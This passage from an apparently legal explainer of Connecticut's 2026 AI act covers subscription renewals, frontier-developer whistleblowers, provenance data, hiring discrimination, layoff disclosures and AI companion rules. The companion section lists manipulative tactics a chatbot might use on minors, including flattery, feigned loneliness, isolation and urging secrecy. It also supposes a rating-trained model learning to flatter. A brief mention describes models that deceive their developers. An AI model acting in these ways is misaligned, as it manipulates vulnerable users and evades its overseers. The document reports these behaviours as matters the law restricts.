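| The monthly allowance falls from 500 images to 300 | The new allowance | Yes |
| The seller gains a right to switch to a weaker model at busy times | The new right | Yes |
| Only the price changes | Probably the price, as a key term, although the list of minimum contents doesn't mention it | Probably |
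| Nothing changes, and the customer never accepted a full notice | The key terms | Yes, on the safer reading |
| Nothing changes, and the customer has already accepted a full notice | Possibly nothing | Unclear |

If the renewal requires her acceptance and she hasn't given it by October 14, the seller cannot renew the plan or charge her card. It could let the plan lapse, move her to a free version or keep providing the service without payment. By contrast, a plan with ordinary automatic renewal continues unless the customer cancels.

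The last row of the table matters most for monthly plans. On a strict reading, every monthly renewal needs its own notice and acceptance. Section 46 supports this reading by naming renewals separately and setting out what a renewal notice must contain. On a looser reading, one acceptance lasts until the terms change, because the seller may renew if it "has provided" the notice and the consumer "has accepted" the terms, and both could have happened months earlier. The looser reading makes more sense, since the strict one would have customers accepting an almost empty notice each month. But it helps only a seller that has already obtained a proper acceptance. The cautious course for October 14 was to send existing customers a full notice and obtain their acceptance before charging them, then rely on that acceptance in November if nothing had changed.

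Section 46 wouldn't forbid the seller from cutting her allowance on October 20 under a power she had already accepted. The notice for the November 14 renewal would probably have to include the lower allowance, because it would differ from the limit at the start of the previous term.

Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions* (2026), an article by lawyers at Covington, calls the law the first AI-specific subscription law they have seen. As under the repealed section, only the Attorney General can enforce the rule. CUTPA's penalty of up to $5,000 per willful violation applies, but section 46 doesn't define what counts as one violation. A seller that willfully renewed 10,000 Connecticut plans without acceptance in one month would face a maximum of $50 million if a court counted each renewal as a violation, or $5,000 if it counted the whole practice as one.

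### Whistleblowers at frontier developers

Section 2 concerns "catastrophic risks", which a company's staff may notice first. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in similar form and from lawful activity by the federal government.

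The section forbids a frontier developer to make, adopt, enforce or enter into two kinds of rule, policy or contract. The first would let the company punish any employee for conduct that Connecticut's general whistleblower statute already protects, mainly reporting suspected violations of law to public bodies. The second would let managers, or colleagues with power to investigate a report, retaliate against safety staff who reported a problem. This protection applies if the staff have reasonable cause to believe the problem shows that the company is doing something that poses a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. Safety staff include people who work on theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), on loss of control over a model, and on models that deceive their developer outside a test.

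Section 2 bans policies and contracts that permit retaliation. This is narrower than a ban on retaliation itself, which is how people often describe it. If a manager fired a safety researcher with no policy behind the decision, the company could argue that it hadn't broken section 2. The researcher might still have a claim under the general statute if she had reported a suspected breach of law to a public body. Her position would be weaker if she had only warned the company internally about something dangerous but legal. The Attorney General could reply that a company that dismisses people for such warnings has adopted a policy in practice. A court would have to decide whether one dismissal is enough to show such a policy.

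The ban also covers enforcement, so it applies to older contracts. If a 2024 severance agreement allowed the company to penalize someone for a protected report, that part of the agreement became unenforceable on October 1, 2026.

#### Notice to employees

Frontier developers must also tell their safety staff about these rights in one of two ways. A company can keep a notice posted at every workplace, give new safety staff an equivalent notice, and periodically send one to those who work remotely. Or it can give all safety staff a written notice at least once a year and make sure each person acknowledges it.

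A company that chose the poster had to have it on the wall on October 1. The annual method sets no date for the first notice, so a company might argue that it has until the end of September 2027. Waiting that long would leave staff uninformed for most of the first year, and the company would gain little because a notice costs almost nothing.

#### The reporting channel due by January 1, 2027

Large frontier developers must set up an anonymous channel through which safety staff can report, in good faith, information suggesting that the company is endangering the public through a catastrophic risk. The company must give the person who reported reasonable updates on the investigation and its response. It therefore needs a way to write back to someone whose name it doesn't know, such as a web portal where the employee logs in with a case number.

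The company must share the reports and updates with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report may not see that report. Section 2 doesn't state a date for the first sharing, but if the quarters are counted from January 1, it would be due by the end of March 2027.

The revenue test uses the most recently completed calendar year, which changes from 2025 to 2026 on January 1, 2027, the day the channel is due. A developer whose revenue first passed $500 million in 2026 therefore becomes "large" that day, before it has closed its books for the year. It would need to build the channel in advance, based on a revenue forecast.

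The penalty of up to $1,000 per violation is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but the other remedies are stronger. The superior court in Hartford can order the company to change its policy, and the order stays in force during an appeal. If the state wins, it can also recover the costs of its investigation, expert witnesses and lawyers.

#### Who is above 10^26 operations

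Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) notes that section 2 uses the same thresholds as the frontier AI laws of California and New York. The threshold of 10^26 training operations no longer separates the most capable models from the rest. Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

Anthropic would not be exempt from section 2 merely because most of the year's models fell below the threshold. A company must comply if it has trained, or intends to train, even one model above the threshold. If most of the year's models were below it, some were presumably above it. Staff who work on the smaller models receive the same notice because they have the same employer.

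Besides the original training run, the count also includes any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the company applies to an earlier model. For example, a developer that uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and 4 × 10^25 more on reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold although neither stage reaches it alone. If the developer also made a lighter product from the same base with only 1 × 10^25 more operations, that model would stay under the threshold at 8 × 10^25. A company that downloads and adjusts someone else's model probably stays under too, because the definition refers to computing power that the developer itself uses, though the wording could be clearer.

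The threshold excludes any company that builds powerful models efficiently enough that it never trains, or plans to train, one above 10^26 operations. Only the general whistleblower statute protects safety staff at such a company. As training methods improve, more companies could build powerful models below the threshold, and section 2 has no mechanism for lowering it. Section 2 also does not require anyone to register or report training compute, so the Attorney General depends on what companies disclose or what an investigation finds.

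The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a "frontier model", but section 2 never defines that term, a gap that could matter more to Anthropic's own staff. California's law uses the term for a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If a Connecticut court did the same, an Anthropic employee who warned about one of the smaller Claude models would not be reporting a catastrophic risk, so the protection for safety staff would not apply and the company's channel would not have to accept the report. The court could instead read the term as any foundation model that a frontier developer makes. That reading fits the section's purpose better, because an employee worried about a weapon or a cyberattack may not know how many operations were used to train the model. Companies can avoid the question by accepting reports about all their models.

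### Provenance data in images, sound and video

Section 15, like section 46 on subscriptions, covers generators that are open to consumers for personal use and have more than one million users a month, so the large consumer AI companies took on both duties on the same day. Government agencies are exempt. Section 15 also applies to free services.

The threshold most likely counts users everywhere, since it isn't limited to users in Connecticut. It has no averaging or grace period, so a generator that passes one million users in December 2026 has to comply that month. It is harder to tell how the rule applies to open models, which people download and run on their own computers. Their makers may not know how many people use them, and anyone who runs the software can remove the part that attaches the data.

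A covered company must do two things:

- Include provenance data in what its system creates or materially alters, to the extent commercially and technically reasonable, so that a consumer can assess whether the content came from the system.
- Use commercially and technically reasonable methods to make the data difficult to tamper with, remove or separate from the content.

"Materially alter" excludes cropping, resizing, filters, changes in brightness and similar edits that don't significantly change what the content appears to show. If someone uses an AI editor to brighten a photograph of a street, the company needn't mark the photograph, but it must do so if the editor adds a crowd.

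The duty doesn't apply to business-to-business sales and licensing, products that only provide video games or interactive experiences, or systems used solely for upscaling, noise reduction or compression. The section doesn't cover text. Companies also don't have to include personally identifying information in the data or reveal trade secrets.

#### The C2PA standard

The only technical standard named in section 15 is that of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Under this standard, the generator attaches a record to the file stating how the file was made, for example that an AI model produced it. It also computes a short digital fingerprint of the content and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Another program can later recompute the fingerprint and check the signature. The check fails if someone has changed the content or the record.

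A C2PA record protects well against tampering but less well against removal. A screenshot is a new file without the record, and websites often strip such data from uploads. Companies can also add an invisible watermark, a pattern in the image or sound itself, which can survive some of these changes and point back to the original record. Section 15 requires reasonable methods against both removal and tampering, so a company that attached only a C2PA record might have to explain why it didn't also use a watermark.

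Whether the C2PA standard is compulsory is also debatable. Companies must use reasonable methods, "including, but not limited to," the relevant C2PA standard. Read strictly, the phrase requires every company to use the standard. The easier reading is that the standard is an example of an acceptable method. A company that uses it is safer on either reading, though section 15 doesn't specify which version is relevant.

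#### What counts as reasonable

The act doesn't define "commercially and technically reasonable", and most disputes will probably depend on what the phrase means. A court would likely look at what comparable companies do. If several large image generators already attach signed records at low cost, a competitor will find it hard to argue that doing so is unreasonable. A company would have a better argument if few programs can read the data in the format it uses, or if it is small and its free tool suddenly became popular.

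The wording also benefits the state, because the standard can rise without an amendment. A watermark too unreliable for general use in October 2026 might be reasonable two years later, and the duty would then require more.

Consumers may see little difference at first. Section 15 requires that they be able to assess where content came from, but it doesn't require a visible label. Unlike California's AI Transparency Act, Connecticut's law doesn't require companies to offer a free detection tool, and a record in a file's metadata is of little use to people who don't know how to open it.

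### Discrimination complaints

Since October 1, 2026, an employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination complaint by pointing to its use of automated employment technology. Section 13 adds this rule to the main state law on employment discrimination, which covers race, religion, age, sex, disability and other characteristics. Section 14 makes a similar change to the law on sexual orientation and civil union status.

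Suppose a company's software ranks 400 applicants and the company interviews only the top 20. A rejected applicant aged 58 alleges that the ranking penalized older people. The company has to defend the ranking as if its own managers had produced it. It cannot excuse the result by saying that the software made the choice, or that it bought the software from a reputable supplier and never saw the applicants' ages.

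The change may be smaller than it looks, since employers were already responsible for discriminatory hiring and had no recognized defense of this kind. Its main effect is to prevent them from developing one. Software vendors may share the liability. Employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb says in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) that courts are letting claims against vendors go forward, as in a case against Workday, but that this doesn't release the employer.

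The two sections also let the state's civil rights commission or a court consider evidence of anti-bias testing and similar efforts. The commission or court can consider the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the tests, the results, and how the employer responded to them. The law firm Paul Hastings expects this to matter mostly in disparate impact cases, in which a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others. These cases are about whether the practice had an unequal effect and whether the needs of the job justify it, not what the employer intended, and a good test is relevant to both questions.

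Another firm, Proskauer, sees an incentive for employers to test their software and document the tests before using it, or to buy products whose developers have done so. Testing can help an employer but doesn't guarantee that it will win, because the commission or court "may" consider the evidence and can give it little weight. A test can also help the other side if the employer doesn't act on the results. If the company in the example had found in March that its software ranked older applicants lower, and then kept using it until October, the applicant's lawyer would want to use that report as evidence.

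The new rule applies only to complaints against employers and their agents for decisions about hiring, dismissal, pay and conditions. The legislature didn't add it to the parts of the same statutes that cover employment agencies that refuse to refer someone and labor organizations that exclude someone. This omission doesn't give a staffing agency a defense based on its software, but a complainant would have to rely on general principles to defeat such a defense.

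Individuals can use these provisions without waiting for the Attorney General. But for the first year, many applicants won't know they have anything to complain about, because employers don't have to tell them about the software until October 2027.

### Layoffs connected with AI

Section 26 adds a question to an existing federal procedure. The Connecticut Department of Labor's *WARN*, a web page for employers, explains that companies with at least 100 full-time workers must give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. In general, the duty arises when an employer does any of the following within 30 days:

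- closes a site or an operating unit, so that at least 50 full-time workers lose their jobs;
- lays off 50 to 499 full-time workers who make up at least a third of the workforce at one site;
- lays off at least 500 full-time workers at one site.

Smaller rounds of layoffs within 90 days can also add up to a layoff that requires a WARN notice. An employer that serves this notice on the department must now disclose whether the layoffs are related to its use of AI or to another technological change.

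Employers have to make this disclosure even if AI had nothing to do with the decision. Workforce Bulletin's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI* also says the disclosure accompanies every layoff large enough to require a WARN notice. Smaller layoffs need no disclosure, so a company that replaces 30 customer service workers with a chatbot will usually not have to report this to the state.

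The duty most naturally applies to notices served on or after October 1, 2026. With 60 days' notice, the first layoffs for which employers had to answer would have taken place around November 30. An employer that served notice on September 30 could have laid people off at almost the same time without answering.

#### The form and the first filings

The Labor Commissioner decides the form of the disclosure. On its WARN page, the department asks for a letter on company letterhead with the site's address, the dates of the layoffs, the number of workers affected and a contact person. The page is undated and may describe the procedure from before October. There is nothing on it about AI or a separate form. Without a form, an employer could add a sentence to its letter, which would at least give the department the information that section 26 requires.

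Giella discussed the Connecticut rule in Newsweek on December 3, 2026, but named no employer that had answered yes. The article also described the duty to tell applicants about AI as already in force, although that duty doesn't begin until October 2027.

New York's labor department has the longest experience with a question of this kind, having added one in 2025. Giella reports that in the following year no employer's WARN notice cited AI. Over roughly the same period, employers across the country openly gave AI as a reason for cutting jobs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts attributed to AI in 2026 through November, or 21 percent of all cuts, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025.

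Giella suggests that either AI isn't driving the layoffs in New York or employers aren't reporting it accurately. The first explanation is hard to accept given the national figures and the state's many large employers, though the national and state counts measure different things. Challenger's total includes reasons that companies give publicly, sometimes to impress investors with their efficiency, and it isn't limited to layoffs that need a WARN notice. An employer answering a state agency gains nothing from saying yes and may expect bad publicity or questions from a union. Goldfarb's explanation is that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until there is clear guidance on what counts.

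Connecticut could easily get the same result. Section 26 has no penalty, and it doesn't explain when a layoff is "related to" AI. If a bank automates its loan processing and dismisses the people who did it, the answer is plainly yes. Other cases are harder:

- A company cuts its marketing staff to pay for AI data centers. The layoffs have to do with AI, but software hasn't taken over anyone's work.
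- A call center closes because its largest client has started using a chatbot. The employer itself doesn't use AI, although "another technological change" might cover the client's decision.
- A manager expects AI to do a team's work within a year and dismisses the team now.

The wording also groups AI with every other technological change. Unless the department's form separates them, the state couldn't count AI layoffs, because a factory that installs new packing machines and an insurer that replaces its claims staff with AI could give the same answer.

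California's law is stricter. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law on September 30, the day before Connecticut's duty began, requiring employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination. The law doesn't change the penalties for breaching the state's WARN law. According to Giella, it takes effect in July 2027, obliges employers to inform workers, and requires the state to publish a summary every quarter. Connecticut employers give their answer to the Labor Department, and section 26 doesn't require anyone to pass it on to the workers or publish it. Connecticut's duty began nine months earlier than California's will, but California is more likely to produce figures that the public can use.

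### The Attorney General's guidance

On September 16, 2026, Connecticut Attorney General William Tong advised consumers and businesses about the act in a press release, *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws*. It opens with rights that consumers would have from October 1, and it covers several laws, including a data privacy law passed in the same session. The part on the AI act lists requirements under two headings, one on chatbots and children and one on AI and employment.

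Most of the requirements on that list did not begin on October 1, 2026. The chatbot rules start on January 1, 2027, and the written notices about employment software start in October 2027, but the release doesn't give either date. Only the item on discrimination by employers who use AI matches the October 1, 2026 date. The release presents it as a new prohibition, but discrimination was already illegal, and sections 13 and 14 of the act only remove a possible defense and allow evidence of testing.

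The release's list also omits the duties that did begin in October, which cover AI subscriptions, frontier developers and provenance data. The Attorney General enforces all of them. A business that planned from the release alone could prepare its employment notices a year early and miss rules that already applied to it. The omission is understandable in a release about consumer privacy, and most readers care more about chatbots that harm children than about metadata.

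The 60-day option to correct a violation applies only to the employment-software rules. Since October 1, 2026, the Attorney General has been able to sue over violations of the rules on subscriptions, frontier developers and provenance data without first offering time to fix them. The office can still choose to send a warning letter, and an investigation can go on for months before the public hears of it.

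## AI companions: rules from January 1, 2027

From January 1, 2027, anyone who provides an AI companion for personal use in Connecticut must have a protocol for users at risk of suicide or violence, keep the companion from posing as a human, and restrict how it behaves with minors. These duties apply to small start-ups as well as the largest AI companies, because there is no minimum number of users. Section 4 of the act defines the terms, section 5 covers users of all ages, and section 6 adds protections for people under 18.

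A person is a "user" under the act only when using the companion in Connecticut, regardless of where they live. This includes a New Yorker chatting on a train through Stamford but excludes a Hartford resident on vacation in Florida.

### Which chatbots count

Section 4 of the Connecticut General Assembly's text defines an AI companion as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses to what the user writes or says and is "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". There are seven exceptions, most with conditions that a product could easily fail to meet.

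| Exception | Conditions | Example that fails this exception |
|---|---|---|
| Business uses, such as customer service, internal research, education and financial services | The chatbot has only these uses, and nobody markets it to consumers as a companion | A store's assistant that the store advertises as a friend |
| Video games | The chatbot is part of a game, replies only about the game, and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or other unrelated topics | A game character that asks about the player's day at school |
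| Voice assistants | A stand-alone speaker that doesn't sustain a relationship or generate outputs likely to cause emotional attachment | A speaker that remembers its owner's family stories and brings them up later |
| Education | A narrow tool for school or instruction, solely for specific curriculum goals, without open-ended companionship | A French tutor that doubles as a pen pal |
| Health care | A system solely for treatment support, such as medication reminders, that doesn't present itself as human, has no anthropomorphic features and isn't meant to meet emotional needs | A medication reminder with a face and a sense of humor |
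| Narrow tools | The tool deals with one topic or function, and its main function isn't discussing mental health | An anxiety coach |
| Suppliers of AI to others | The supplier doesn't solely determine the use, interface or setting in which people meet the AI | An AI developer's own consumer app |

A product needs to qualify for only one exception, and the exceptions overlap. The medication reminder with a face doesn't qualify for the health care exception, but it probably qualifies as a narrow tool. The strict conditions for health care and education will therefore matter mainly for products that cover several topics. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the exception for narrow tools may not cover a product whose main function concerns mental health.

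The exception for voice assistants adds almost nothing, because it covers only smart speakers that can't sustain a relationship, and the definition of a companion already excludes those.

CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) warns that the rules may unintentionally cover customer service tools. The first exception removes most of that risk, but the word "only" leaves some. If a bank's chatbot answers questions about accounts but will also talk about a customer's divorce, the bank can't be sure that the exception applies. The chatbot would still be outside the rules if it kept no memory of earlier conversations, because it couldn't sustain a relationship.

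The act's exception covers a supplier that does not solely determine how people use its system. Davis Wright Tremaine omits "solely", which makes the exception sound narrower than it is. If a developer licenses its model to a start-up and they design the app together, the developer still qualifies because it didn't make those decisions alone. The start-up that offers the app to the public is the operator.

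Websites where members create characters for other members to talk to may try to use the same exception by arguing that the member who wrote the character determined its use. This argument seems weak, since the website runs the character and provides it directly to the people who chat with it.

### A general-purpose chatbot with memory

An assistant might help people with homework, recipes, travel plans and personal advice, and remember earlier conversations. It clearly has a natural language interface and gives adaptive, human-like responses. Whether it can sustain a relationship is less clear, because the act doesn't define "relationship". Its maker could argue that remembering a user's job and allergies is just record-keeping, like a pharmacy's customer files.

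The assistant is probably a companion. The test is what the system can do, so it doesn't matter that most people use it for spreadsheets. Someone who confides in it every night, and gets replies that follow on from the night before, has something most people would call a relationship, even if it is one-sided. None of the exceptions applies, because the assistant isn't limited to business uses or to one topic, and its maker controls the app. The committee version of the bill exempted systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, but the act has no such exception.

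Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that the companion rules may lead to age gating or significant redesigns for many general language models as well as companion bots. Removing an assistant's memory feature might not be enough to avoid the rules, because if users can reopen a saved conversation and continue it, the act doesn't specify whether that counts as one interaction or several. An assistant that keeps nothing between conversations has the strongest case for being outside the definition.

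### The safety protocol

An operator may not provide a companion without a protocol for users in danger. It has four parts:

1. The companion must use "evidence-based methods" to detect anything a user expresses that clearly indicates a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence. The operator must also have measures to keep the companion from encouraging any of these.
2. When the companion detects such a risk, it must refer the user to suitable resources for mental health evaluation and treatment, including the 988 suicide prevention line.
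3. If it detects a risk again after that referral, it must refer the user to mental health services in a way consistent with "clinical best practices and expertise".
4. The operator must post the protocol in a prominent public place on its website.

An operator doesn't break the rule if its companion misses a vague remark, because the user's words must "clearly" indicate a risk. For example, "I can't do this anymore" might refer to a job, a marriage or life. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the act doesn't define "evidence-based methods" or "clinical best practices", so operators can't be certain which detection tools or clinical advice are good enough. A company that tested its detector on realistic conversations and had clinicians review the results would be in a much better position than one that searched for keywords.

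Davis Polk's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* (2026) describes the further referral as a step beyond the laws of California and New York, which require operators to refer users to crisis services but don't require a further referral. It is also the hardest part to carry out, because the act doesn't limit the time between the first referral and the second sign of risk, which could come five minutes or a year later. The operator therefore has to keep a record of the first referral, which is sensitive information, even if the user has turned off the memory feature.

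Section 4 defines a mental health service as one "provided by an operator", so the third step, read literally, would have a chatbot company send a suicidal user to its own treatment service. The definition was probably meant for section 6, which restricts companions from offering such services to minors, and a court would be unlikely to apply it to the third step.

Section 5 doesn't require a human to read the conversation, or the operator to contact the police, a parent or an ambulance, even when a user threatens someone else. The companion must refer that user to mental health resources, but the section doesn't require anyone to warn the person in danger.

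### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Section 5 has two rules about honesty. The first requires the operator of every AI companion to take reasonable measures to stop the companion from claiming to be human, including when asked, and from contradicting any notice that it is not human.

The second rule is narrower and requires an operator to give notice only if the companion would lead a reasonable user to believe that it was human. WilmerHale's *What Companies Should Know About Connecticut's New Omnibus AI Law* (2026) omits this condition and presents the notice as a general duty. An operator may not need to give notice for a well-known assistant that everyone recognizes as software, but is more likely to need to for a companion with a human name, a photograph and a natural voice.

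The operator can display a written label throughout the conversation. Otherwise, it must give a spoken or written notice at the start of the first interaction in any 24-hour period. It must repeat the notice at least every hour for users under 18 and at least every three hours for adults.

Suppose a 16-year-old and an adult each talk to such a companion from 6 p.m. to 10 p.m. without a break, and neither has used it in the past day.

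| Method | 16-year-old | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent label | Visible for all four hours, no reminders | Visible for all four hours, no reminders |
| Periodic notices, if the opening notice counts for the first period | 6:00, 7:00, 8:00 and 9:00 | 6:00 and 9:00 |
| Periodic notices, if it doesn't count | 6:00, then one in each of the four hours | 6:00, then one before 9:00 |

The wording supports either way of counting. An operator that reminds minors every 55 minutes and adults slightly more often than every three hours would comply under both. A permanent label is simpler, but it doesn't work for a voice-only companion.

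The schedule also depends on what "continuous" means, and the act doesn't state how long a break must be to end a continuous interaction. If the teenager stops at 6:50 for dinner and returns at 7:20, the operator could argue that a new interaction has begun and the next reminder isn't due until 8:20.

The operator's duty to give hourly reminders depends on the user's actual age. Section 5 has no exception for an honest mistake, and the defense in section 6 doesn't cover this duty. An operator that had good reason to think the 16-year-old was 25, and reminded her only every three hours, would have broken the rule, although the Attorney General might not think the case worth bringing. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that some operators will use the one-hour interval for everyone, and the risk of such mistakes is a good reason to expect this.

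According to Morrison Foerster, Connecticut's reminder intervals match those of Washington and Georgia and are among the stricter state requirements. California and Oregon require reminders for minors only every three hours.

### Protections for minors

Section 6 applies when the operator "knows, or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. Before providing a companion to that person, the operator must have measures that meet or exceed industry standards to prevent it from:

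- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, physical violence, harm to others, disordered eating or illegal use of alcohol or drugs;
- offering mental health services, with an exception for companions designed for that purpose;
- discouraging the minor from seeking help from a licensed mental health professional or an appropriate adult;
- engaging in romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction;
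- using any of eight manipulative techniques to keep the minor talking;
- optimizing engagement in a way that disregards these protections.

The eight techniques are prompting the minor to use the companion for emotional support; praising the minor excessively; mimicking a romance; pretending to be hurt or lonely when the minor wants to leave; isolating the minor from family and friends or fostering unhealthy dependence; encouraging secrets from parents; discouraging breaks; and asking for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going.

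A technique counts only if someone intends it to extend the interaction, and intent could be hard to prove. If a company trains a model to get high ratings from users and the model learns to flatter them, nobody may have intended the flattery to keep teenagers online. The Attorney General could instead rely on the separate rule on optimizing engagement, which doesn't mention intent.

The exception for mental health companions applies only if the developers follow clinical best practices and have clear lines of accountability for harm. The minor and any professional treating the minor must also have easy access to information about what the companion does, its limits and its privacy policies. The companion must state at the start of each interaction that it is not a licensed professional, and nobody may market it as a substitute for one.

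DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) warns that the law may function as a ban on chatbots for people under 18. It is based on the committee version, which prohibited giving minors a companion if it was reasonably foreseeable that the companion was "capable of" harmful behavior. Operators could hardly have met that test, because almost any large language model can produce a harmful reply if someone tries hard enough. The act instead requires operators to have preventive measures that meet industry standards, and one bad reply doesn't prove that an operator lacked them. Davis Polk and Sidley still describe the old test, which makes the act look stricter than it is.

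The new test has its own weakness because the act doesn't name an industry standard for companions, though section 15 names one for provenance data. If most companies have poor safeguards, a new operator could copy them and argue that it meets the standard.

#### Knowing a user's age

Sidley notes that the act doesn't require operators to verify ages. But "reason to believe" is a broader standard than actual knowledge, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks operators may have to consider contextual signals. An operator that never asks for a birth date could still have reason to believe a user is a minor if she mentions her tenth-grade biology teacher.

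The operator has a defense to the conduct rules if, before providing the companion, it knew or had reason to believe that the user was at least 18. The defense matters only when the evidence of the user's age is mixed, because an operator with no reason to suspect that a user is a minor hasn't broken section 6 anyway.

Suppose the girl with the biology teacher had signed up with a false birth date that made her 21. If "before providing" refers only to the day she joined, the false date might protect the operator for as long as she keeps the account. If it refers to each new conversation, the operator has to reconsider her age once she reveals that she is a minor. The second reading is more sensible, because the first would let a company collect birth dates and then ignore anything users said that gave it reason to doubt them. WilmerHale expects the defense to make age checks more important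 to operators, and a reliable check would be stronger evidence than a date that anyone can invent.

#### Parental tools

Operators must also give minors and their parents or guardians tools to manage screen time and account settings. The act doesn't set a daily limit, require a parent's consent or give parents a right to read conversations. A basic timer and a page of settings might be enough. The tools must be available before the operator provides the companion to a user it has reason to believe is a minor.

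### Who can enforce the rules

Both sections leave enforcement under CUTPA "solely" to the Attorney General, but only section 5 adds two sentences that expressly rule out private suits. It is therefore uncertain whether private suits are barred under the protections for minors, where families have the most reason to sue.

The case against private suits is stronger. The word "solely" would mean little if parents could also enforce section 6, and section 39, on social media, omits it. The legislature also dropped families' right to sue, which was in the committee version. A parent's lawyer could answer that if "solely" were enough to bar private suits, the two extra sentences in section 5 would have no purpose, and courts try to avoid readings that make words useless.

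Wiggin and Dana's *2026 Legislative Session* (2026) calls the fuller wording a "belt-and-suspenders approach" meant to prevent any ambiguity, and lists section 6 among the provisions that only the Attorney General can enforce. That explanation weakens the argument from the missing sentences, because if the fuller wording is only an extra precaution, the shorter wording should be enough without it. WilmerHale, Davis Polk, Sidley, Morrison Foerster and the Future of Privacy Forum also read the companion rules as not allowing private suits.

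Other accounts differ, and some seem to rely on the old text. DLA Piper describes the committee version's right to sue as part of the law. Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* (Marmor et al., 2026) does the same, although it came out after the governor had signed the act. Davis Wright Tremaine's account contradicts itself. Its introduction says the law allows private suits over minors' use of companions, but a later passage says the Attorney General has exclusive authority. CBIA states that the Attorney General enforces the rules for adults and that minors have a private right of action, but it doesn't explain whether this comes from the missing sentences in section 6 or from the earlier bill.

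The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's analysis of the amended bill is harder to dismiss because it follows the final wording. It says that only the Attorney General can enforce the companion rules, "but" it describes private suits as barred only for the protocol, the ban on claiming to be human and the notices. A plaintiff would cite that sentence to argue that private suits could be brought under the other rules, though the analysis may only be repeating the difference in the act without taking a position on it.

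Even if a court allowed private suits under section 6, CUTPA would still require a loss of money or property. A teenager who spent $300 on virtual gifts because a companion said it would leave otherwise would have the most promising case, since section 6 covers that technique and the loss is easy to prove. A teenager whom a companion had cut off from his friends might have suffered more and still have no CUTPA claim. California's companion law is more favorable to private plaintiffs. According to Davis Polk, anyone harmed by a violation of that law can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

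## State agencies' deadlines and programs, 2026 to 2030

By early December 2026, only two of the act's deadlines for public bodies had passed, and both concerned the legislature's working group on AI policy. Officials had to name the group's first members by July 31, but it is unclear whether they had named all of them by then. The chairs had to hold its first meeting by August 31, and the group probably met that day.

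### The AI working group

Legislative leaders, senior members of two committees and the governor appoint the working group's 16 voting members. Six seats are for the AI industry, companies that use AI and their trade associations, and two are for small firms, so business has half the votes. Unions, academics and the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering have two seats each. The remaining two members can come from any background, as long as they know the subject. The act doesn't reserve a seat for consumers, so a consumer group's best chance of a vote is one of these last two seats.

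Half the voting members must be present for a decision, which requires a majority of those present. Five members could therefore adopt a recommendation at a meeting of eight. The business members can't outvote everyone else at a full meeting, but they could if a few other members were absent.

Another 13 members have no vote. They include the Attorney General, the Treasurer and the Chief Data Officer, any of whom can send someone else. The group also includes the three chairs: Senator Maroney, Representative Roland Lemar and Vince Wilczynski of the science academy.

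The evidence for the August 31 meeting is indirect. *Connecticut's AI Working Group Holds Inaugural Meeting* (2026), a Connecticut Senate Democrats press release dated Wednesday, September 2, places the meeting in "this week". Two later meetings, which the public affairs channel CT-N has recordings of, were both on Mondays (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group September 14th Meeting*, 2026; *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group November 16th Meeting*, 2026). If the first meeting was also on a Monday, it was on August 31. A Tuesday or Wednesday meeting would have been a day or two late, with no legal consequence.

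According to a release from Connecticut Senate Democrats, voting members attended the first meeting, so at least some officials had made their appointments by then. The release doesn't give the appointment dates.

Under the act, the group must recommend who should be liable when an AI agent makes a mistake while acting for a small business, whether to create a court for technology cases, and who should sit on a permanent AI council. It must also propose legislation on general-purpose AI models and on requiring social media platforms to signal when they show AI-generated content. At the first meeting, members agreed to sort the state's existing AI laws and efforts into things to start, stop and continue.

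The report is due on February 1, 2027, five months after the first meeting, which is probably too little time to study everything on the list in depth. The group dissolves on the due date or when it submits the report, whichever is later.

### Programs without a deadline

Several programs that began in May or July 2026 have no deadline for their first results. For example, the Attorney General must work with a nonprofit organization to appoint a technology fellow, but the act sets no date for the appointment. The fellowship program ends on June 30, 2029, no matter when the fellow is appointed.

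The Office of Higher Education must work with an alliance of colleges on a program that includes a yearly research symposium, quarterly meetings about the skills employers need, and a yearly competition to solve state agencies' problems with AI. A report on possible solutions is due within 60 days of each competition, but the act doesn't set a date for the first one.

The Comptroller's role in a health AI competition is optional and lasts until June 30, 2027. If the office gives competitors health data, it must follow standards for removing patients' identities. Competitors must first agree in writing not to sell the data, use it for another purpose or try to identify anyone.

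Public schools have had to include AI in computer science since July 1, 2026, so 2026–27 is the first full school year under the rule. The act doesn't specify grades or hours. New teachers' training must include computer science, but lessons on the responsible use of emerging technologies are optional, so new teachers may not have studied AI.

### Limits on agencies' use and purchase of AI

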